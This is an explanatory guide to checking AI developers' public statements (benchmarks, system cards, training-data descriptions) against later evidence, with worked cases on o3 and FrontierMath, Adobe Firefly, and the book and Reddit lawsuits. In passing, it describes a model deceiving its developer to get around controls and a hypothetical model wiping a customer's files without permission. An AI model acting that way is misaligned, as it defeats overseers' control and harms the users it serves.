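# Checking AI companies' descriptions of their systems against the record

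## What AI companies publish about their systems, and who relies on it

When an AI company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new model (the trained program that answers questions, writes code or operates a computer for its user), it also publishes information about how well the model performs, which dangers the company tested for, what went into the training and what happens to the data that users type in. Most of this is self-report, meaning statements a developer makes about its own system or conduct without outside confirmation. Many self-reports are accurate, but courts, regulators, journalists, independent testers and occasionally the companies themselves have contradicted others.

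Readers can rarely tell from a statement's wording whether it is accurate, so it helps to know which document it came from. An AI company's documents have different authors, get different amounts of outside scrutiny and expose the company to different penalties.

### Six kinds of document

Most people first learn about a new model from its launch post, the announcement on the developer's website. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers coding, cybersecurity, science, safety, data privacy, and price on a single page. Launch posts often rely on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models, and a benchmark table lists the new model's scores beside those of its rivals.

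Anyone with access to a model can in principle rerun a public benchmark on it, but second measurements are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. That party is usually an outsider, such as a public leaderboard, so the figure is not the share of scores reported by developers themselves. Scores from the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks, which set a model long tasks with tools, at 15.1%.

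A launch post usually refers readers to the system card for details of safety testing, as Anthropic's did for Claude Fable 5. A system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers how useful the model would be to someone building a biological weapon or planning a cyberattack, how it answers harmful requests, how honest it is, how it behaves when working on its own, and how it scores on dozens of capability tests. It covers training data in less than a page. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some, including METR, an organisation that tests what advanced models can do.

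Cards also change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gained a list of corrections within two days. Most were small; several figures had the wrong model's name. A quotation from a card therefore needs the date of the version.

An AI company's privacy policy sets out what user data it collects, whether it trains models on that data, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it, including after the user deletes it. The terms of use govern what customers may do with the product. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a policy on data retention and deletion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did so for 13 companies, as one of a hundred indicators of how much each company discloses. A company earns that point by publishing the policy, and no inspection of its servers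 is required.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. The rules typically depend on thresholds. Anthropic has one for a model that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The system card reports how the company applied these rules. In its September card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

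Outside reviewers grade frameworks, but only on their text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider 75% for its commitments to share evaluation results. The provider had promised to publish a model's capabilities, relevant evaluations and risk classification, while protecting commercially sensitive information and avoiding the spread of dangerous knowledge. The provider decides how much to withhold under those two exceptions.

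An incident is an event in which a model acted outside what its developer intended or permitted. Incident reports are the least settled of these documents because the company usually learns of the event first, from its own logs, and then decides whether to tell anyone else. The public still does not know how common serious incidents are. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a non-profit's review of 13 organisations, rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leaders and limited in the rest of the field.

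*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) now requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers only deaths and injuries after a loss of control or a theft of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. If a model wiped one customer's files without permission, most people would call that an incident, but the developer would not have to report it to California.

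The last category is statements to officials: testimony, letters, answers to inquiries and regular filings. The public never sees many of these. Under the same act, the largest developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Partnership on AI sees a wider shift towards private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and new laws.

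| Document | Who writes it | Who outside checks it | What a false statement can bring in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, benchmark table | The company, partly as advertising | Anyone who reruns a public test; few do | A case for deceptive advertising |
| System card | The company, whose staff also run most of the tests | Invited testers, for some parts | In California, a civil penalty if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
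| Privacy policy, terms | The company and its lawyers | Nobody as a matter of routine | A case for deceptive practices |
| Safety framework | The company | Reviewers who grade the text | In California, a civil penalty for misstating compliance |
| Incident report | The company, from its own logs | Officials or the injured party, in some cases | In California, a civil penalty, also for failing to report a critical incident |
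| Statement to officials | The company's executives and lawyers | The officials who receive it | Prosecution, for a knowing lie to a federal agency |

### What only the developer can see

A sceptical reader has little to compare these documents with, because only the developer has the training data, the logs, the unreleased models and the results of its internal tests.

A finished model does not come with a list of its training texts, so outsiders have to infer them from its output. Wan and colleagues found that training data, computing power and the use of models after release are among the subjects companies disclose least about. No company in their index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memory. The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in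 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain some of the drop, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points.

Logs record what users typed, what the company deleted, what its staff approved and what its models did. They are stored on machines the company owns or rents. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include access to logs among the conditions necessary for outside scrutiny. They also note that companies rarely share the results of their internal audits, so these audits may improve the product without outsiders learning much.

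Outsiders have no access to some models. A developer may use a system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Even a released model can have versions that the public cannot use. During training, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and some results in its system card come from that version, so a member of the public who tried to repeat those tests would be running them on a different model.

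Companies choose how much of their internal test results to show outsiders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the company gives outside evaluators little more than a yes or no. At higher levels it explains its methods, and at the highest it hands over full transcripts of its tests and its analysis of how well the safeguards worked. Evaluators can verify the reported results and catch a wrong method or a misleading number only at the highest level. However, full transcripts may contain hazardous information, which the company would have to redact.

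Public tests have a milder version of the same problem. To repeat a benchmark run, a tester needs to know settings such as how much randomness the model had in choosing its words and how long its answers could be. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders only 16.6% of them, which suggests that careless habits across the whole field explain part of the missing information.

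*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details about safety and security should stay confidential, since a precise account of where a safeguard fails would also help people defeat it. Its objection is that the developers who hold this information have a conflict of interest. A developer judges whether its model is too risky to release while competing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders can seldom tell from the published record the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. The few with greater access work under private contracts, and the developer has a large say in when they test, what they test and what they publish.

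Several of these authors work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, so they have a stake in the additional auditing they propose. But their description of who holds what information does not depend on that proposal and is supported by developers' own documents.

### Who relies on the documents

Customers rely on what AI companies publish. A business choosing which model to license reads the scores, safety results and privacy terms, and uses them to decide whether its staff may paste confidential files into the product. According to Brundage and colleagues, such buyers typically combine what the company publishes with what third parties have found. The company has better access to its own systems, but third parties have less reason to slant their findings. Insurers face the same problem more acutely, and some have responded by refusing to cover harm from AI.

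Regulators use company statements to decide what to examine. In California, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports from developers, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Governor, the legislature or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents, but for incidents inside a company, the office depends mainly on the company's account or on an employee who comes forward.

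When legislators decide what to make compulsory, they tend to start with what companies already do. In the findings that open its 2025 act, California noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The act made this practice compulsory. It also requires a transparency report, and developers can meet that requirement by putting the information in a system card, a type of document that companies devised and still write themselves.

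Researchers and commentators use system cards to decide which behaviour to examine more closely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter essay published two days after the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, goes through the new system card under headings that follow the card's numbered sections. A careful reader can dispute a developer's reasoning this way, but disputing the underlying measurements takes access that the card doesn't provide. Developers also use each other's reports. The scores for competing models in Anthropic's card come mostly from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so a score that one company reported for its own model can appear as fact in another company's table.

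Members of the public make the most decisions about AI systems, and the smallest, such as whether to describe a medical symptom to a chatbot. Few will open a 200-page card before deciding. Even professionals struggle with the technical material. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results, and the policy staff among them said they need clear conclusions and have little time to piece the technical parts together. Most people therefore learn about a system from the launch post or a news story based on it.

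### One product, five statements

Tarn, a company invented for this example, sells an assistant that drafts letters for medical clinics. In its system card, Tarn writes that it trained the model on licensed medical texts and no patient records, and that the model refused 99% of requests to invent a diagnosis. In its privacy policy, it promises to delete every letter after 30 days. In its launch post, it announces a score of 94% on a benchmark of medical questions. In its safety framework, it commits not to release any new version until a review board outside the product team has approved it.

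These are five separate statements, and any of them could be false while the other four are true, though a clinic manager may well read them as one general assurance that the product is sound. Each also needs different evidence: an inventory of the training data, the contents of Tarn's storage, a fresh run of the benchmark, the test transcripts or a new set of trick requests, and the review board's records. With ordinary access to the product, the clinic could rerun the benchmark and try its own trick requests. For the other three statements, it has to rely on Tarn's word unless the records come out through a court, a regulator, an auditor or an employee.

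The checks follow in that order: training data, retention, performance, safe behaviour and internal controls.

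## How to decide whether a statement was contradicted

The same six-step procedure works for all five kinds of statement. The order of the steps matters because a reader who starts from the contradicting evidence tends to remember the original statement as saying whatever that evidence contradicts.

### The six steps

The first step is to save the statement's exact wording with its date and, for a launch post, the hour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra. The announcement gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it presents invented things as fact) as 4.2% at 2:23 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next evening. Two people could therefore have quoted the post accurately and given different rates. A copy in a public web archive is better than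 a screenshot because anyone can open it.

The next step is to record the model version, product tier and period the statement covers. The AI safety researcher Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that a name like GPT-4 refers to a family of models that the company keeps changing. Tiers also matter. For example, later versions of the Astra post credited an older OpenAI model with a cybersecurity score from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

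The third step is to state what observation would make the statement false, before looking for one. Only statements that an observation could refute are worth checking further. Chan quotes two claims from Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3 Opus. One was that the model showed "near-human levels of comprehension", and it is hard to think of a result that would refute that. The other was that it scored 86.8% on a multiple-choice benchmark, which someone could refute in an afternoon by rerunning the benchmark.

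The next step is to look for later evidence in newer versions of the same document, the company's posts about its next model, reruns of its tests by outsiders, court filings, regulators' announcements and news reports. The search should also cover evidence that supports the statement.

Fifth, the statement and the evidence should describe the same thing. For a test score, that means the same model, questions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's April 2025 results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives o4-mini 33%, because it counts every problem the model solved at least once in 20 runs. Both figures are correct,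 and they don't contradict each other.

The last step is to record the company's reply, also word for word and with its date, because replies can change too. OpenAI published the Astra post, withdrew it and published it again. It told Forlini first that the cause was a software bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason.

### Five outcomes

If the later evidence agrees with the statement, it stands. A difference between what the company said publicly and what somebody later documented is a gap, and every gap falls under one of five outcomes. Tarn, the invented company that sells a letter-writing assistant to clinics, can provide an example of each.

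| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| False when made | Tarn says it trained on no patient records, and its own inventory from that month lists thousands. |
| True when made but later changed | Tarn deletes letters after 30 days, as promised, then announces that it will keep them for 90. |
| True only of another version or test set-up | Tarn's 94% benchmark score came from a larger model than the one it sells. |
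| Literally true but misleading by omission | The assistant refused 99% of requests to invent a diagnosis, all of them in English, and Tarn knew it refused only half in Spanish. |
| Alleged and unresolved | A former employee says the review board never met, Tarn denies it, and nobody has produced the minutes. |

A company can also mislead by omission when it tests a set-up that differs from its product, depending on how much it tells readers. If Tarn named the larger model beside the score, a careful buyer could have discounted the score. Otherwise, the score belongs under omission.

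Every accusation starts as "alleged and unresolved", and many stay that way for years. Readers should not take this label to mean "probably guilty".

### How much each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. A consent order (third row) is a binding settlement with a regulator, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
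|---|---|---|
| Company admission | The fact admitted, since the company had reason to deny it | Anything beyond its wording, which often leaves out who knew and for how long |
| Court finding | A disputed fact, after both sides have had the chance to present evidence | Facts the case did not turn on |
| Regulator's finding or consent order | A finding: what the agency concluded, often from internal records. A consent order: what the agency alleged and what the company must now do | A consent order alone does not usually establish that the allegations were true |
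| Replicated measurement | How one version performs under known conditions | How a different version performed, or what the company knew |
| Complaint | That a particular party makes the accusation, sometimes with documents attached | That the accusation is true |
| Press report | What the reporter saw, and what named people said | More than its sources support; ten articles from one source count once |

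This order suits questions about a company's conduct. For a question about a test score, a replicated measurement is better evidence than a court judgment, because the court would have to rely on someone's measurement anyway. The weight of a court ruling also depends on what it decided. When a judge lets a lawsuit go forward at an early stage, the judge has normally assumed the allegations are true for the sake of argument, so the ruling doesn't show that they are.

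An admission ranks as the strongest evidence only when it comes from the company and goes against its interest. If a company confirms something flattering about itself, that is more self-report. Statements by former staff belong in a separate category. Meta denied boosting its Llama 4 scores, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them. Because he no longer spoke for Meta, his remark is insider testimony rather than an admission by the company.

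Press reports start with a low rank, but they vary so much that some deserve a higher one. Forlini's account of the Astra post is stronger than most complaints because it relies largely on archived pages that any reader can open.

### A worked case: o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model in a livestream titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Nobody outside the company could use the model yet, as Willison (2024) inferred from the title in *Live blog* before the stream began. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said that every offering then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, and that with o3, "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes him.

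Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. A company can raise it by letting the model reason for longer, or by running the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Both methods use more computing per question, so an "aggressive" setting is expensive to run.

The chart OpenAI published in December also contained a lower figure, which the press mostly ignored. Readers often missed the meaning of the shading on such charts, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). On charts for the earlier o1 model, the solid part of a bar showed accuracy on one attempt and the shaded part showed a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI (2025) explained a chart in its announcement of the smaller o3-mini the same way. If the FrontierMath chart followed that convention, the lower figure was o3's score on a single try. The day the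 chart came out, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. A later article, The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, compared 25.2% with the old 2% without mentioning the computing setting.

Chen's statement described OpenAI's internal results with heavy computing, so a record showing that those runs scored below 25% would prove it false. A low score from the eventual product would only refute a claim that customers would get over 25%, which Chen did not make.

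OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, about 10%, which was close to the lower figure in OpenAI's December chart.

#### Comparing like with like

The two headline scores came from different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was not the model shown in December and did not offer that model's level of test-time compute. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had tested both. The December model scored 76% at its lower computing level and 88% with the limits lifted. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On its high setting it answered only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score, so the comparison doesn't include the product's best performance. Still, these results show the drop on a second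 benchmark, measured by a different organisation.

Epoch AI says in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it took no part in OpenAI's runs. It offers three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's results and its own: OpenAI may have used more test-time compute, a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code and try again), or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

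A quarter of the 180 early problems is 45. If the larger set included all 180, a model that solved those 45 and failed every added problem would still have scored between 15% and 16%. So the change of problems probably can't explain the whole fall to 10%, and the weaker model or the smaller computing budget must account for some of it. The results for o3-mini support this, since OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* relays a comment in which Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, attributed OpenAI's scores to far longer reasoning than users could get.

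OpenAI's reply was consistent with this. In the week of the launch, Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might show "disparities" as a result. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reported that the product scored 27.4% on FrontierMath and beat "both previous models by a wide margin". If the released o3 was one of those two models, as the rest of the post suggests, OpenAI's own figure for it was well below 25%.

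#### Who paid for the test

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark with a reputation for independence. The benchmark's problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to prevent a model from being tested on questions from its training data (Fortune, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising.

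Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. In a new version of its paper posted on the day of the livestream, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support" without explaining who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know either of these things.

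The rest came out in January 2025 through a complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, posted on the forum LessWrong. The post relayed a second-hand report that OpenAI had the answers, and its author knew of no agreement that stopped the company from training on them. In a reply, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed the access, called the lack of openness a mistake, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. The evidence on funding and access therefore went from a complaint to an admission within one thread. The thread did not settle whether OpenAI trained on the material, because outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, and one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that anyone could check a written one either.

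Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate despite OpenAI's access, but added that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on problems held back from OpenAI. Besiroglu had written as though this holdout set already existed. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging about the holdout set muddled and objected that OpenAI would still own and see its 50 questions, even without their solutions.

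Results from a later model are somewhat reassuring. OpenAI has the answers to 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If the model had been trained on the answers OpenAI has, it should have done better on the 28. But the test involved a different model and different problems, so it can't rule out that o3 was trained on known answers.

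#### The verdict

Chen's statement was true only of a different version of the model and a different test set-up. This verdict depends partly on trusting OpenAI's internal figure, since no outsider has repeated the December run. But Chen named the special computing setting, the chart included a lower score that Epoch's test later matched, and ARC Prize independently tested a model in December that was much stronger than the one OpenAI sold in April.

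The failure to disclose OpenAI's funding and access gets a separate verdict. Describing FrontierMath as a set of unpublished problems was literally true, but it was misleading to leave out that OpenAI, which had the record score, owned the problems and had most of the answers. Epoch accepted the blame for its part. OpenAI shares the blame because Epoch could not name OpenAI without its permission.

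Neither verdict shows that OpenAI lied. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. Nobody has shown that the internal runs scored below 25%, let alone that Chen knew it. TechCrunch also wrote that the lower score did not mean OpenAI had lied "per se". Internal logs showing a score below 25% would change the verdict, and so would proof that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers and hidden it.

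A fair complaint remains. Chen compared an unreleased model, run on an expensive setting, with products people could already use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told viewers to expect the full o3 shortly after the end of January. Viewers had good reason to think the model released under that name would score about as well.

The 25% and 10% scores are out of date and don't show what current models can do. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which raised all models' scores. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier.

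### Two common errors

Whether a statement was contradicted depends on what the company did on the date of the statement, and whether it went on repeating the statement after its practice changed. A later change of policy doesn't make the original statement a lie, although some critics count it as one. For example, OpenAI's launch post for o3 (2025) introduced a model that has since disappeared from ChatGPT, and a note at the top now warns that the availability details date from April 2025. None of this is dishonest. But suppose that in March Tarn starts keeping letters for 90 days and leaves "30 days" in its privacy policy until June. The policy is true until March and false for the next three months, so a clinic that signed up in April has a grievance that one that signed up in January may not have.

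Defenders of the companies make the opposite error and excuse any statement whose wording was accurate. Chan thought in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark results were almost always correct, but that the headline impression was often wrong. If so, a checker who tests only the literal wording will clear nearly all of these claims. In one of Chan's examples, every number was correct, but GPT-4o's lead looked bigger than it was because OpenAI disclosed in a caption that GPT-4o had used a helpful prompting method but not that its rivals hadn't used it.

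A checker can catch such cases by writing down what an ordinary reader would have concluded, then asking whether the missing fact would have changed that conclusion. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients would have wanted to know that Tarn's 99% figure covered only English. The omission misled the clinic even if Tarn was only careless, and Chan warns that exaggeration need not be deliberate.

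## Checking statements about training data

Most developers describe their training data in a few stock phrases, and each phrase covers very different practices.

| Phrase | What a reader may assume | What the phrase leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Publicly available data" | The owners put it online for anyone to use | Whether the owners agreed. Anyone can download a pirated book, so a pirate library is publicly available too |
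| "Licensed data" | The people who made it agreed to AI training | Who granted the licence, whether it mentioned AI, and whether it covers all of the data or only most of it |
| "We respect sites that opt out" | The company has nothing from those sites | Pages it copied before the site opted out, copies on other sites, and data it bought from somebody else |

One unlicensed file is enough to refute the claim that a model was "trained only on licensed data", but refuting "trained mainly on licensed data" requires an inventory of all the training data. The claim that the data was "publicly available" is the hardest of the three to refute, because almost anything a company can download without a password qualifies. Companies may also train on customers' chats, but their privacy policies govern that use.

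### How robots.txt works

A website's owner usually opts out through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. The file is addressed to crawlers, the programs that companies use to copy web pages automatically. Two lines are enough to turn one away:

    User-agent: ExampleBot
    Disallow: /

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler. A crawler that follows the convention downloads this file first and then skips the pages listed there.

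A crawler can ignore the file. To keep one out, a site owner needs a firewall rule that blocks its requests, and the firewall has to recognise the crawler, normally by the name it sends or the internet address it comes from. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, offers tools for both the file and the firewall rule. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Cloudflare engineers Corral, Singhal and colleagues, reports that over two and a half million sites had used the company's tools to refuse AI training.

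The file also works only from the day the owner adds it. A company that copied a site in 2022 and obeys an opt-out added in 2024 can truthfully say that it respects opt-outs while still training models on the 2022 copy.

### False descriptions and unlawful use

Whether a company described its training data accurately is a separate question from whether it used the data lawfully. Suppose the invented company Tarn copies textbooks from a pirate site and announces that it trained on "books available online". A court might order Tarn to pay the publishers, but the description would still be literally true.

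Adobe's image generator Firefly is close to the opposite case. Adobe called it "commercially safe" when it released it in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024), Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images, and contrasted this with competitors such as Midjourney, which had scraped pictures from across the internet. Adobe also promised to protect business customers against copyright claims. MarTech's *Legal risks loom for Firefly users* quotes Claude Alexandre, an Adobe vice-president, calling that promise "a proof point that we stand behind the commercial safety" of the features.

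In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, some of them from Midjourney. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* traces the report to statements in Adobe's discussion group on Discord. The images were part of Adobe Stock. iMore quotes an Adobe employee as saying "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version of Firefly". Adobe did not dispute this. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'* reports a spokesperson's reply that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the "very small subset" made with AI, goes through rigorous moderation.

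Whether Adobe's statement was true depends on its wording, which Bloomberg and MarTech report differently. If Adobe said "mainly", as Bloomberg reports, the statement was true, because the AI-generated images also came from Adobe Stock. MarTech reports that Adobe said "only" licensed content, which is harder to defend, because a contributor who uploads a Midjourney picture can license that picture to Adobe but not the scraped photographs Midjourney was trained on. Bloomberg's wording is the safer basis for a verdict, and on that wording the statement was literally true but misleading, because it left out the AI-generated images. Their use weakened the contrast with Midjourney that customers were paying for.

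None of this shows that Adobe broke the law. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it was not misleading consumers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). She also doubted that the AI-generated images made Firefly any less safe to use commercially. The episode concerns the Firefly of 2023 and early 2024 and is not evidence about the models Adobe sells now.

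### Court discovery and the book cases

Adobe's staff volunteered the information, but when staff keep quiet, the strongest tool is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. Discovery can establish where a company got its files, who approved the download and what they knew. Investigators can't reliably learn any of this from the finished model.

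In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. But he let the claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports. Alsup wrote that "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library," as quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

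Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before any trial. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the payments go to owners of books in Anthropic's downloaded copies of two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The settlement's list of 482,460 works is an unusually detailed public record of what one developer collected. But it leaves out every book without a timely US copyright registration, so it is much shorter than the download, which ran to millions of books. Books are on the list because Anthropic downloaded them, whether or not it trained a model on them.

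Anthropic responded to the final approval by stressing the part of the case it had won. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Fortune (2026) that Alsup's ruling showed "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". By early September 2026, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and one author had filed a notice of appeal over the excluded books and the size of the payments, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

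The authors sued Anthropic over copying, so the case did not decide whether Anthropic had ever described its training data falsely. It therefore does not justify marking any of the company's statements as contradicted, and the $1.5 billion settlement does not prove that Anthropic lied about its data.

The parallel case against Meta is closer to a disclosure problem. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Meta tried to license books from publishers, gave up when this proved harder than it had expected, and then took books from pirate libraries through a torrent network, where users download pieces of a file from each other. Meta used the books to train several versions of its Llama model.

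A Meta research paper had disclosed training on portions of Books3, a set of about 196,000 books scraped from the internet, but Meta had not publicly indicated that it had torrented data from LibGen, according to a news report held by the AI Incident Database. The torrenting became public when a court unsealed staff messages, including one in which an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a [Meta-owned] corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The authors suing Meta also alleged that the question had gone up to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and that the AI team had received approval.

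The paper's statement about Books3 was true but incomplete. Whether it was also misleading depends on which versions of Llama Meta trained on LibGen, since a paper about one version does not have to describe the next one's training data. Lawyers for the writers who sued Meta attacked a different defence, the "so-called 'public availability'" of the pirated books.

Meta has done better than Anthropic on the law so far. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria (2025) held that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. The judge considered the pirate libraries relevant to whether Meta had acted in bad faith, but found the law unsettled on whether bad faith matters. Publishers Weekly notes Chhabria's warning that the ruling does not make Meta's use of copyrighted material lawful in general; these plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm. A second phase of the case concerns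 uploading, because a torrent program usually passes pieces of a file to other users while it downloads. The plaintiffs' main brief is due on 11 December 2026 and the hearing is set for 25 February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

Discovery can check a company's statements only if someone with the right to sue does so. It takes years and covers only the facts that matter to the claim, and much of what it uncovers stays between the parties. Alsup wrote of the Anthropic settlement that "each side was reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts", but some filings in the case remained sealed until January 2026, months after the two sides signed.

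### Server logs and the Reddit case

A website's server records the time of every request, the page requested, the name the visitor gave and the internet address the request came from. The site's owner can search these records for a company's crawler without anyone's permission and compare the dates of its visits with what the company said.

The discussion site Reddit has used its own logs to dispute a statement by Anthropic. In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive had accused Anthropic of exploiting its content, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "Reddit has been on our block list for web crawling since mid-May" and that "we haven't added any URLs from Reddit to our crawler since then". Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) quotes the full sentence and calls it "demonstrably false". Reddit says its logs recorded Anthropic's bots accessing its content more than 100,000 times in the following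 months.

The spokesperson's statement is specific enough to check, but a total of 100,000 requests could be explained in several ways. Engadget's *Reddit is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its data without permission* quotes a Reddit comment about "accessing or attempting to access" its content, so the count may include requests that Reddit's servers refused. Even attempts would cast doubt on Anthropic's statement that it has blocked itself from the site, unless the crawler only fetched robots.txt and left, as a well-behaved crawler does. The requests might also have come from a bot that opens pages for users rather than one that collects training text, or from a stranger using the name of Anthropic's crawler. A site owner can test for an impostor by comparing the requests' internet addresses with those Anthropic publishes. Someone with access to Anthropic's own logs could settle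 most of these questions.

Reddit also offers two pieces of evidence about earlier training. The first is a 2021 paper in which more than thirty Anthropic researchers and founders described training on Reddit comments. This is an admission, but only about research models of that period. The second is a reply from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which said it had trained on Reddit data. That reply is almost worthless as evidence, because a chatbot has no access to a record of its training and can produce a plausible answer either way.

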